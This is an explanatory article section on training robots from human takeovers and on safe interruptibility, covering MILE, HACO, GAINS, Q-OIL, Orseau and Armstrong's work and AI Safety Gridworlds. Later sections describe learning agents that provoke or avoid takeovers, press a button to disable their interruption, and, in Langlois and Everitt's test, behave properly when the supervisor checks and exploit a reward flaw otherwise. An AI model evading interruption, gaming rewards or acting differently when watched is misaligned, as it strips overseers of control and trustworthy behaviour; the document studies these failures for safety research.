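### Modelling the decision to intervene

*MILE*, by Yigit Korkmaz and Erdem Bıyık, models the supervisor's decision directly. A person usually has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so they compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do:

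probability of a takeover = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − c)

Here c is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 for 0, 0.84 for 1 and 0.16 for −1. Suppose the supervisor's action is 2 points better than the robot's at the kerb and equally good on a clear pavement. If c is 1, the supervisor takes over with a probability of 0.84 at the kerb and 0.16 on the clear pavement. If c is 3, the probabilities fall to 0.16 and about 0.001.

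The same formula shows how much the robot can learn from silence. When c is 1, a supervisor is about five times as likely to stay silent on the clear pavement as at the kerb. When c is 3, the supervisor is only 1.2 times as likely to do so, and silence is very weak evidence of good driving. A supervisor who has to log in to a robot before steering it will let more mistakes pass than one who already has a hand on the joystick.

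*MILE* trains two networks together. One is the robot's new policy, which stands in for what the person would do, and the other models what the person expects the robot to do. Training adjusts both so that the formula predicts the recorded takeovers as well as possible. When the person doesn't take over at a step, training makes the new policy more likely to do what the person apparently expected and accepted.

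Korkmaz and Bıyık tested this on a real robot arm that had to fit an eight-sided block through a hole. After four rounds of three attempts each, the robot succeeded 80 per cent of the time, while methods that copied corrections improved little. In a further study with ten people, the formula predicted takeovers better than a network trained only to recognise them.

The model uses only the current situation, so it cannot represent somebody who waits to see whether the robot will recover. *Q-OIL* suggests that people often judge over a longer period. Korkmaz and Bıyık also assume that the supervisor can accurately predict what the robot will do. The formula has no term for attention, so it cannot distinguish a supervisor who is looking at a phone from one who is satisfied with the robot or unwilling to make the effort.

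### What silence means

Silence can also mean that the supervisor has seen a problem and is waiting. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people identical runs of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Participants could intervene once per run by sending the robot to a new location. Novices stepped in earlier than more experienced participants, who gave the robot time to free itself. One participant waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved the problem by then. Ten seconds of silence from a novice therefore probably means that nothing looks wrong, while an experienced operator may be watching a robot that is stuck. However, the most experienced group had only five members.

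A lack of intervention doesn't always mean a robot is doing well, since the person supervising it may not be watching. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, with one operator at the wheel, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never predicted her path correctly. The operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, looked down about 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

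The operator of the Uber automated vehicle that killed a pedestrian had spent 34 per cent of her time in the vehicle glancing at her phone, SiliconANGLE (2019) reported from the investigation. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*. A training method that treated a lack of intervention as approval would have counted some of the drive towards the pedestrian as good driving.

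Distraction was the probable cause, but the NTSB also blamed Uber for failing to deal with "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. Uber had a camera facing the operator but rarely reviewed the recordings. In robot training, such recordings could help show whether a person who didn't intervene was paying attention. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) describes software that combines a driver's head orientation with vehicle data to classify attention as regular or low. A robot's designers could discard the steps without interventions when attention was low. They would lose some data but would no longer count mistakes as approved when nobody was watching.

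A remote operator may be paying attention, but to another robot. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, tracked people's eyes as they watched six camera feeds from two robots, then asked them why their gaze had shifted. The patterns varied between participants. A training program with gaze records like these could treat a lack of intervention as approval only for the robot the operator was looking at.

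Even a conscientious supervisor becomes less attentive. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* measured drivers' attention from their brain responses. Attention fell early in automated driving, apparently because the task seemed undemanding, and declined separately after prolonged driving, whether automated or not. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, reviewed how having too little to do makes drivers less able to respond to threats. The rarity of critical events is another known cause of lapses, according to *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*.

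As a robot learns from takeovers, it needs fewer of them, so its supervisor is likely to miss a larger share of the mistakes that remain. These studies are of people in cars, who are themselves at risk. Remote supervisors do not share that risk, so their attention may decline faster.

### Late, missed and needless takeovers

A robot trained by RLIF can drift without a penalty if it steers back before the supervisor takes over, so it can drift further when the supervisor takes over late. On a wide pavement, a patient supervisor may want to allow this, but the robot would learn the same thing from a supervisor who was just slow to react.

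Late corrections are also worse training examples. Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data, using a program as the supervisor. The humanoid scored 4,165 with prompt takeovers and 3,343 with late ones. It could learn from late takeovers how to recover from a large error, but not how to correct a small one.

When the supervisor misses a mistake, HG-DAgger doesn't train on it, and RLIF gives it the same score as good driving. Expert Intervention Learning trains the robot to treat the action as acceptable. In Zhu and colleagues' highway test, this method produced the fastest car, but the car crashed or left the road in every run. However, they had changed the method because labelling all 30 steps before a takeover as bad had worked poorly. They left those steps unlabelled and kept only the labels marking earlier steps as acceptable. This probably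 made the car more reckless than the original method would have.

People's attention doesn't lapse at random, so missed interventions weaken the penalty more in some situations than in others. The same drift might carry an average penalty of 0.9 at a busy crossing and 0.1 on a quiet street after an uneventful hour. A robot that also earns a reward for speed could then learn to take more risks on the quiet street.

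Needless takeovers penalise good behaviour. In one of Jiang and colleagues' four tunnels, the robot explored more ground by itself than after people intervened. Across all four, the robot did not do significantly better with novices intervening than it did alone. Supervisors' confidence ratings would not have identified the needless interventions, because novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 and the most experienced group rated theirs at 6.8.

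Suppose the impatient supervisor takes over and drives the delivery robot round a pushchair one in every five times the robot waits. Waiting then carries an average penalty of 0.2. If the supervisor never objects when the robot squeezes past, doing so carries no penalty, and the robot learns to do that instead. A robot that copies the supervisor's corrections also stops waiting.

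## Why do some robots freeze, and others provoke takeovers?

If a robot is penalized equally for every takeover, regardless of what it was doing, it may learn to stay where it is. If there is no penalty and the supervisor's corrections raise the value the robot assigns to the situations that led to them, it may learn to provoke more takeovers. Both happened with versions of one simulated car trained with a method called HACO (Human-AI Copilot Optimization).

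### Learning to drive without a reward

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, trained the car on simulated roads with traffic, cones and warning triangles. One person sat at a steering wheel and pressed a paddle to take over when the car was heading for danger. The car received no reward for distance, speed or arrival. Instead, HACO adjusts the policy to make the following as large as possible on average:

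proxy value + randomness of the actions − expected cost of takeovers

The proxy value replaces the missing reward. At every step of a takeover, training raises the value of the person's action and lowers the value of the action the car proposed. The backup then spreads these values to earlier steps, including those where the person did nothing. The randomness term favors trying different actions wherever the person tolerates them. The last term comes from a second value function, which adds up the discounted costs of future takeovers.

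The simplest cost would be 1 for each takeover. Li and colleagues chose one that depends on how much the two drivers disagree:

cost = 1 − cosine similarity of the car's action and the person's action

An action here consists of two numbers, one for steering and one for accelerating or braking, so it can be drawn as an arrow. The cosine similarity is 1 if two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose the delivery robot is at the kerb, and its supervisor steers right and brakes (0.6, −0.8). If the robot proposed to steer left and speed up (−0.6, 0.8), the cost is 2. If it proposed to steer left and brake (−0.6, −0.8), the similarity is 0.28 and the cost is 0.72. If it proposed exactly what the supervisor did, the cost is 0. Only the direction counts, so the cost would also be 0 if the robot proposed the same correction at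 a tenth of the strength.

HACO applies this penalty only at the first step of a takeover, on the grounds that this is when the car's action conflicts with what the person wants. If the person takes over late, the car may already be correcting its mistake, and a fixed penalty can then punish that correction, as RLIF's can. The cosine penalty barely punishes it if the person steers the same way as the car.

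### The car that stayed put and the car that left the road

Training lasted 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and the person drove for just over a quarter of those steps. The car then drove alone on 50 road layouts not used in training. The driving score counts progress, speed and arrival. Li and colleagues also trained three altered versions.

| Version | Success rate | Driving score | Collisions per journey |
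|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.83 | 349 | 0.79 |
| Fixed cost of 1 per takeover | 0.00 | 23 | 0.42 |
| No cost for takeovers | 0.00 | 85 | 1.07 |
| Fewer, longer takeovers | 0.40 | 220 | 0.87 |

With the fixed cost, Li and colleagues write, the car did not move from its starting point, although its score of 23 suggests that it sometimes crept forward. It also had the fewest collisions, so a count of collisions alone would make it look the safest.

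When training included no penalty for takeovers, the car drove straight at the edge of the road. Li and colleagues conclude that it had learned to make the person take over all the time. In the tests nobody took over, and the car left the road.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that even the full version drove slowly and often gave way at junctions. They attribute this to the corrections, because the person usually rescued the car by slowing it down. A car trained by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded about as often and scored 387, which fits their explanation because the score rewards speed. But that car needed a million training steps, during which it committed about 2,800 safety violations, compared with about 30 for HACO.

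*HAIM-DRL* (2024) describes a similar method with an added penalty for braking that disrupts the traffic behind. In one journey chosen for illustration, the HACO car braked to a standstill three times, while the car with the added penalty did so once, at a roundabout where it had to give way.

The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because each altered version was run only once and HACO is sensitive to details. Peng, Mo and colleagues retrained HACO in the same simulator for *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2023). It succeeded in 36 per cent of journeys when people corrected it with a steering wheel, 14 per cent with a keyboard and none with a gamepad. The team included all three of HACO's creators, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the low success rates. Other chance details of a single run might also reduce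 success to zero.

The specific ways the cars failed are harder to attribute to chance, because they recurred. *HAIM-DRL* reports that a car stayed still when takeovers carried a fixed penalty and drove toward the boundary when they carried none, though these results again come from single runs, and the method shares most of HACO's design. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021), which describes HACO's forerunner, a trained policy supervised the car. Without a penalty for takeovers, that car also drove directly toward the boundary, and takeovers became extremely frequent. Since the supervisor wasn't a person, slow human reactions can't have caused this, and the car did it even though it also received a task reward.

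### Why standing still had the higher value

In HACO, the person decides whether to take over by looking at the situation on the road, so a fixed penalty for a takeover is the same whichever action the car was about to take. The car can learn from the penalty that it should have avoided the situation, but not what it should have done once it was there.

Suppose the delivery robot is at its depot and still drives badly. If it sets off, a takeover follows after 20 steps. If it stands still, the supervisor loses patience and takes over after 100 steps. With HACO's discount factor of 0.99 and a fixed cost of 1, counting only the first takeover, the expected costs are:

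- setting off: 0.99²⁰ × 1 ≈ 0.82
- standing still: 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 1 ≈ 0.37

Standing still incurs less than half the penalty that driving does. Its penalty will stay lower until the robot can drive for more than 100 steps without a takeover, and a robot that stands still gets little practice at driving. The proxy value encourages the robot to move, because it favours the supervisor's own driving, but this effect was evidently too weak in Li and colleagues' car.

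With the cosine cost, the comparison can reverse. Suppose that when the supervisor takes over from the moving robot, the robot is often doing roughly the right thing, so the cost averages 0.3. When the supervisor takes over from the stationary robot and accelerates, the robot is braking, which is the exact opposite, so the cost is 2. The overall cost is then about 0.25 for setting off and 0.73 for standing still.

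This may not be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues attribute the freezing to badly timed takeovers, which left the car unable to tell good driving from bad. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* offers some support, because its car did worse with less competent supervisors. Its method automatically adjusts the weight on takeovers during training, and the paper's explanation is that erratic takeovers pushed this weight up until it damaged learning.

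### Why the edge of the road had the higher value

The opposite failure is easiest to explain with the scores from proxy value propagation, the method for which Peng, Mo and colleagues retrained HACO. Like the Coco robot described earlier, it scores the person's action +1 and the overridden action −1. HACO's proxy value works similarly but has no fixed scale.

Suppose the delivery robot has begun to learn its supervisor's correction at the kerb, and the best action there has a value of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first move to the left, ten steps earlier, is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. Going straight is worth only about 0.37, because the robot meets no takeover until another kerb 100 steps away. Drifting left has the higher value because it leads sooner to a place where somebody has shown the robot what to do.

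This would be harmless if the robot then made the correction itself. But Li and colleagues point out that the proxy value describes the combined driving of the car and the person. During training, the person always steered back from the edge, so driving toward it got a high value whether or not the car could have recovered alone. HACO assigns a cost to takeovers, which lowers that value.

The same confusion limits what Li and colleagues' safety proof guarantees. They bound the risk of failure during training in terms of how often the person acts unsafely or misses an unsafe action by the car. The bound covers the person and the car driving together, so a car that made a careful person drive the whole way would easily satisfy it.

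In a preliminary experiment, Peng, Mo and colleagues gave a robot a reward of +1 for every step under human control, and it learned to misbehave constantly so that the person never handed back control. With a discount factor of 0.99, a permanent takeover is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, while a robot that never needs help gets no reward. They could not balance this with a reward of −1 for the overridden action, because that action was never carried out. The state it would have led to is unknown, so the value update has no next value to use. Proxy value propagation avoids this problem by directly setting the values of the human's action and the overridden action.

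That method has no separate penalty for takeovers, yet its car did not drive off the road. It succeeded in 86 per cent of test journeys with a keyboard and 92 per cent with a gamepad. The penalty in HACO is therefore one way to prevent provoked takeovers, but it is not always necessary.

Several differences might explain this. Proxy values stay between −1 and +1, whereas HACO's values can grow without limit when people push a gamepad's stick to its extremes. When Peng, Mo and colleagues restored HACO's kind of value training in a second simulator, success fell from 73 to 27 per cent. Half of each training batch came from human driving, and the researchers advised people to drive the first episode or two themselves. So ordinary driving also had a value near +1, which would remove most of the advantage of heading for the kerb.

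The pavement robot that Peng and colleagues trained in 15 minutes combined these proxy values with copying. It did not freeze either. To pass the emergency-stop trials, it had to set off again once the person had left.

### Adding a reward for success

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the lack of a task reward harms RLIF's performance. They trained a simulated arm to open a cabinet, once with RLIF's original penalties alone and once with an added reward for success and a penalty for safety violations. The two versions did about equally well for the first 3,000 steps. Then the version without the success reward rapidly got worse. They attribute this decline to the arm learning mainly to avoid takeovers.

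The corrections in the recordings had probably drawn the arm towards the handle at first, and no reward kept it there. But the test was harder on RLIF than the original experiments were. The operator could take over at most five times in each attempt, so an idle arm could lose at most 5 points. An operator free to step in whenever the arm stalled might have kept it working.

GAINS, Zhang and colleagues' method, combines RLIF's penalty of 1 for a takeover with a reward of 10 for success. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) had already described adding a takeover penalty to an ordinary driving reward. On real robots, GAINS also deducts 0.05 for every ordinary step, so a robot that stands still for 100 steps loses about as much reward as it would from five takeovers.

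To cope with inconsistent timing, GAINS estimates 25 values for each action, ranging from the worst outcomes to the best. Training discards the most optimistic estimates. To act, GAINS draws several candidate actions from the policy and compares them by the average of their worse outcomes.

Suppose the delivery robot can pass a pedestrian quickly or slowly, and each choice has ten equally likely outcomes. Passing quickly yields 9 points in eight of them and −1 in two, for an average of 7. Passing slowly always yields 6.5. An ordinary value function therefore rates passing quickly higher. GAINS compares the averages of the worse half of the outcomes, which are 5 for passing quickly and 6.5 for passing slowly, so it passes slowly. Stopping for good yields 0, which is worse than passing at either speed.

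The robot chooses passing over stopping only because it has already learned that both ways of passing can lead to success. Early in training, before the success reward has spread back to these actions, the robot has encountered little except takeovers, and the most cautious choice is to do nothing. This fits the finding described earlier that GAINS became safe but unproductive when the success reward spread more slowly.

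The degree of caution is adjustable. When Zhang and colleagues scored the arm's actions by the worst tenth of their outcomes, it took longer to learn to pick up a cube but eventually did about as well as with milder settings. Learning was also less efficient when they averaged over nearly all the outcomes, probably because the prospect of 10 points outweighed the occasional penalty. Removing the cautious choice lowered success at arranging boxes by 13.4 per cent and added 28 safety violations per training run.

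On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, GAINS passed 90 per cent success within an hour. In simulation, it recovered from deliberate disturbances in 80 per cent of trials on average. The share of each episode that the supervisor controlled fell during training for every method tested, including methods that ended far behind GAINS on the harder tasks.

### Rewarding the correction but not the mistake

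*Q-OIL*, cited earlier for its study of when people step in, also describes a training method. It gives the robot a small bonus, rather than a penalty, for each step of a correction, on top of a reward for success. Peng, Mo and colleagues' robot, which earned +1 for every such step, shows the danger that a bonus will teach a robot to provoke takeovers.

In this example, the delivery robot's correction lasts 15 steps, each step earns a bonus of 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Once the robot can reproduce the correction, an ordinary backup adds up the discounted bonuses, which raises the value of the start of the correction by about 0.79. The first move to the left, ten steps earlier, gains 0.79 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.28. Going straight gains nothing, so the bonus rewards drifting left.

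*Q-OIL* prevents this with two value functions:

- task value = task reward + γ × task value of the next action
- optimistic value = task reward + bonus + γ × task value of the next action

The robot chooses actions by the optimistic value, but both backups use the task value, which contains no bonuses. Each corrective action therefore gains exactly 0.1, and the drift gains nothing. This encourages the robot to try what the supervisor did at the kerb without further encouraging it to go there. The robot also copies the corrections, with a low weight. As takeovers become rarer, steps with a bonus make up less of the training data, though the old ones stay in the recordings.

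In a grid-world test with a noisy supervisor, a single value function spread the bonus over every square the program had visited, and the program got stuck. With two value functions, the values rose towards the goal and the program reached it. The researchers then varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 on three simulated arm tasks. As the bonus grew, success fell with one value function but hardly changed with two.

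The separation isn't perfect. A neural network gives similar values to similar situations and actions, so some of the bonus can reach steps that resemble a correction. As with HIL-SERL, the success reward can also give the drift some of the credit for a rescued delivery, and *Q-OIL* has no penalty to offset that.

Tests with people suggest that these leaks did not lead robots to provoke takeovers. Four participants supervised six methods, two of them versions of *Q-OIL*, on two simulated tasks, lifting a block and moving a can, for a total of 48 training runs. *Q-OIL* had the highest success rate and needed fewer takeovers than the rival methods. HG-DAgger learned something but relied too heavily on imperfect corrections, while RLIF and HIL-SERL failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. HIL-SERL had done far better in its inventors' own trials, so the step limit probably explains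 part of its failure.

The results on real robots are consistent with this. *Q-OIL* reports fine-tuning a large pretrained model to use two robot arms to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. With the bonus, the robot completed the task in 50 per cent of trials, after 17 takeovers in training. A version that copied the corrections and learned from success, but received no bonus, never completed the task and needed 36 takeovers. If the bonus had taught the robot to seek takeovers, the version with the bonus would probably have needed more of them. However, each version was trained only once, and the one supervisor knew what a good result would look like.

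### What each method needs

GAINS and *Q-OIL* each beat RLIF and HIL-SERL, but on different tasks and with different supervisors. Neither team tested the other's method. The choice between GAINS and *Q-OIL* depends largely on what information a robot's designers can supply.

Both methods need a success signal. For real tasks, Zhang and colleagues used 20 demonstrations to train an image classifier that provides it. GAINS also needs takeovers that tend to follow mistakes, though their timing can vary. It can learn from takeovers even when the corrections are clumsy, because it never copies them.

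*Q-OIL* depends more on the corrections and less on their timing. The corrections only need to be better, on the whole, than what the robot would try by chance. When the researchers varied the skill of a simulated supervisor, most methods, including HG-DAgger, succeeded with perfect corrections. *Q-OIL*'s lead was largest with the weakest supervisors, who themselves succeeded around 50 per cent of the time.

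HACO and proxy value propagation don't use a success signal, so the robot has to learn what the task is from the corrections. Peng, Mo and colleagues state that their method assumes the person always demonstrates the desired action and pays attention throughout. RIFT needs neither a success signal nor corrections, but it needs a prior policy that already does most of the task.

Success is easy to detect for a delivery robot, because the parcel either arrives or it doesn't. A reward for arrival would remove the incentive to park, but it would not reliably stop the robot from relying on rescues. The forerunner of HACO drove at the boundary despite its task reward, so some penalty for takeovers would still be useful.

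A success signal also does little to correct for a supervisor's bad habits. Suppose the robot is waiting for a pushchair, and an impatient supervisor takes over and steers round it. GAINS penalises the waiting, *Q-OIL* gives the swerve a bonus, and the reward for arrival also favours the swerve because it gets the parcel there sooner.

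## Can the choice of learning algorithm stop a robot from avoiding interruptions?

Even without a penalty, a takeover can reduce a robot's reward, for example by delaying a parcel. Whether the robot then learns to avoid takeovers depends partly on the learning algorithm.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. The robot isn't penalized for the shutdown, but it earns nothing from that trip. Going outside becomes less rewarding than the designer intended, so the robot may learn to stay indoors.

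Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't change what it eventually learns to do, so it learns neither to seek interruptions nor to avoid them. Its policy must end up as good at the original task as the best policy for a world without interruptions, however often people interrupt it.

The agent still obeys the interruptions. If p is the probability that one takes effect in a given situation, then

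probability of executing action a = p × supervisor's probability of a + (1 − p) × robot's own probability of a

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) argue in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that installing an off switch is easy, but training an agent that doesn't learn to keep people from using it is hard. They therefore call it misleading that newspapers described this work as "Google's big red button".

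Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has given the robot the correct reward, so the robot has nothing to learn about its task from an interruption. RLIF makes the opposite assumption, and its robot learns the task largely from the timing of takeovers.

### Turned back at the gate

Suppose the delivery robot can reach a customer through a forecourt or along a side street. The forecourt leads to a gate, where the robot can either deliver the parcel, which is worth 1, or turn back, which is worth 0. The side street is slower, so a delivery that way is worth 0.8. The supervisor turns the robot back at the gate on half of its journeys through the forecourt. Nobody penalises the robot for this, and the example ignores any further discounting.

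Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, update their values in almost the same way:

- Q-learning: value of an action = reward + γ × value of the best next action
- Sarsa: value of an action = reward + γ × value of the next action actually executed

Q-learning and Sarsa both learn that going on at the gate is worth 1 and turning back is worth 0, but they value the forecourt differently. Q-learning calculates its value as if the best action will follow, which gives 1. The robot keeps heading for the gate, and the supervisor keeps turning it back half the time. Sarsa averages over what actually happens at the gate, which gives the forecourt a value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. With Sarsa, the robot learns to take the side street, where nobody turns it back.

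Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn values that don't depend on the supervisor's interruptions, whereas Sarsa is on-policy and learns the value of the robot and the supervisor acting together. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They also give a modified version, Safe Sarsa, which uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy in its update instead of the one the supervisor forced. Under that policy, the robot nearly always goes on at the gate, so the value of the forecourt rises to about 1.

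Q-learning also gives the robot no reason to seek takeovers. When the supervisor steers the robot back from the kerb, Q-learning calculates the value of being at the kerb as if the robot itself would take the best action there. If the robot can also steer back, the supervisor's presence doesn't increase that value.

The proof requires the robot to keep trying every action in every situation. If the supervisor turned it back every time, it would never learn what lies beyond the gate. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the robot sometimes ignore the button, less and less often as training continues. Under one of their schedules, with its constant set to 1, the button would still fail about 7 per cent of the time after a million steps, which would be unacceptable beside a road. But El Mhamdi and colleagues, who use similar schedules, point out that these cover the worst case, in which somebody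 tries to interrupt at every step. A supervisor who sometimes lets the robot through the gate already gives it the experience it needs.

### When the executed action differs from the proposed one

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this analysis to other algorithms and other kinds of override. Its model, the modified-action Markov decision process, adds one function to the usual description of a reinforcement learning problem. The function gives the probability of each executed action, given the situation and the robot's whole policy. It can represent a fixed safety limit, a damaged motor or a supervisor, including one who checks what the robot would do in other situations before letting it continue. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) describes the model as the closest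 formal match for the drone overrides it studies.

Langlois and Everitt analyse four algorithms:

- **Q-learning** ignores overrides. Its values depend on the reward for each executed action, on what follows that action and on the best action after that. An override changes none of these.
- **Virtual Sarsa** uses the same update as Safe Sarsa. It ignores overrides too, because it takes the next action from the robot's own policy.
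- **Empirical Sarsa** is ordinary Sarsa, which uses the executed action. It adapts to overrides in later situations but ignores one that may happen now. At the gate the robot would still try to go on, but earlier in the journey it would avoid the gate.
- **Evolution strategies** adapt fully. They try out many slightly different policies and favour those that earn the most reward, including any that earn it by getting round the supervisor.

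Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms on a small problem in which a program chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and then whether to complete it properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the program acts in reality, a supervisor checks what it would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the program earns −3. The program also has a 10 per cent chance of being sent to the place it didn't choose.

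Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The last column gives the average reward that follows from these rules.

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
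| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

Q-learning gives reality a value of 3, the reward for an exploit that the supervisor never allows. By that estimate, choosing reality should return an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, but it actually returns 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. Empirical Sarsa learns that reality ends in an abort and stays in simulation. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaves properly when the supervisor checks it and exploits the flaw when the task is real.

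Langlois and Everitt argue that the programs with the lowest reward are preferable, because their repeated attempts show the supervisor that the reward has a flaw. This is a good argument as long as somebody is watching. But a robot that ignores overrides doesn't learn to need fewer of them, so the supervisor's workload doesn't shrink.

Langlois and Everitt also reject the explanation that off-policy algorithms ignore overrides and on-policy ones adapt, because Virtual Sarsa ignores overrides and they class it as on-policy. But if on-policy learning means learning the value of the behaviour actually carried out, Virtual Sarsa stops being on-policy once somebody overrides the robot. Even under that definition, the distinction doesn't explain why Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies, both on-policy, behave differently from each other. The researchers also tried REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient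 method that adjusts the policy directly towards actions that earned more reward. It behaved differently from the other four algorithms, and they left the explanation to later work.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) later corrected the diagram of the model in *Discovering Agents*, because the original could suggest that the robot sees the override before it chooses an action. In the corrected version, the robot chooses from the situation alone, and overrides influence its policy only through training. They add that the training process adapts to changes in the overrides, but a frozen policy generally doesn't. A delivery robot that has stopped learning therefore won't begin to avoid a new supervisor, but it will keep any avoidance it has already learned.

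### The off switch

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test of safe interruptibility with neural networks. An agent had to cross a small warehouse, drawn as a grid. It lost 1 point per step and earned 50 for reaching the goal, which ended the episode. The route went through a narrow corridor, where one square had a 50 per cent chance of interrupting the agent. An interrupted agent stayed on that square, still losing a point per step, until the episode ended at 100 steps. The agent could disable the interruption by first stepping on a button, but this made the route longer.

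Suppose the direct route takes 8 steps and the route past the button takes 12. The direct route earns 42 without an interruption and −100 with one, an average of −29. The route past the button always earns 38, so an agent that simply maximises its reward should press the button.

The researchers trained two then-recent algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. A2C is an on-policy method that adjusts its policy according to the rewards it actually receives, and Rainbow is a neural-network version of Q-learning with several refinements. They ran each 20 times for a million steps and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts.

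Rainbow normally adds up the rewards from several steps and then estimates the value of the remaining steps. Leike and colleagues switched this off because those rewards depend on the actions taken, which would have made the algorithm partly on-policy. Calling a robot's learner off-policy therefore doesn't guarantee that it will ignore overrides.

Langlois and Everitt repeated the test on a slightly altered grid, using tables of values instead of neural networks. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not press the button, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies did. Some Virtual Sarsa runs fluctuated during training, probably because of the fixed learning rate.

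### Which action goes into the record

To make Rainbow ignore the interruptions, Leike and colleagues also had to change which action its software recorded. When the interruption held the agent in place, the agent might choose to move left while the environment executed a move up, into a wall. The software had to record the move up.

At the gate, the value Q-learning gives to going on depends on which action the software records. If the software records the executed action, each override adds an example of turning back and earning nothing, and the value of going on remains 1. If it records the proposed action, each override adds an example of going on and earning nothing, so the override looks like part of the environment's response to the robot. Going on then succeeds in only half of the records and has a value of 0.5. Q-learning gives the forecourt the same value, so the robot takes the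 side street.

Sometimes this is what the designer wants. In another of Leike and colleagues' grids, an agent on its way to a gold coin worth 50 points could drink a flask of whisky worth 5. Drinking it made 90 per cent of the agent's later actions random, so it took far longer to reach the coin. Rainbow drank the whisky because Q-learning calculates the value of the rest of the journey as if the agent could still walk straight to the coin. When Rainbow used a Sarsa update instead, it learned to avoid the flask.

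Langlois and Everitt likewise found that some algorithms avoided disabling the off switch and others avoided drinking the whisky, but none avoided both. They suggest recording the action before the whisky changes it, so that Q-learning learns the effect of drinking. This works only if the change depends on what the robot would do in its present situation, and not on its policy in other situations.

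The designer of a delivery robot could treat wheel slips and supervisor interventions differently. If a wheel slips on ice, the software should record the steering command the robot proposed, so that the robot learns to avoid ice. If the supervisor takes the controls, it should record what the supervisor did. Storing both actions, as Peng and colleagues do, lets the designer use either one for training.

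Neither record shows what would have happened without the override, so a robot that the supervisor always steers away from the road gets no example of driving into traffic. Even if its learning ignored interruptions perfectly, the robot could still propose driving into the road.

### Two cars on a narrow road

The guarantee for a single robot can also fail when several learn together. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Each car gets a reward for speed and a small penalty for getting too close to the car in front. Adam, in the leading car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. But when Bob's car is close behind, Adam doesn't brake because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to follow closely, since the reward for the extra speed outweighs the penalty.

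This could happen even though nobody penalised the takeovers, and even if each car used an algorithm that is safely interruptible for a single car. Adam's behaviour is part of the world in which Bob's car learns, so Bob's car can adapt to interruptions of Adam's car. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that interruptions don't bias the value updates if each learner observes every car's action and uses a suitable rule, such as Q-learning. If each learner observes only its own actions, the software can detect interruptions and remove the affected records. A company with many robots on the same pavements would need one of these measures.

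### When the takeover carries a penalty

The Q-learning results concern overrides that change what the robot does without adding a reward or penalty. If takeovers are penalized, avoiding them becomes part of the objective, and an off-policy algorithm optimizes for that too.

Suppose the robot still earns its reward for delivery but loses 1 point for its last step before each takeover, as in RLIF. Half of the journeys through the forecourt end in a takeover, so Q-learning now gives the forecourt a value of 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The side street is still worth 0.8, so the robot switches to it at the gate. Any penalty above 0.4 would make the robot switch.

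Luo and colleagues tested this by leaving RLIF's off-policy learner unmodified and changing only the rewards in its data. The learner updates its value estimates like Virtual Sarsa, so without a penalty for takeovers it should tend to ignore them. With the penalty, takeovers in the simulated pen task became rarer as the success rate rose.

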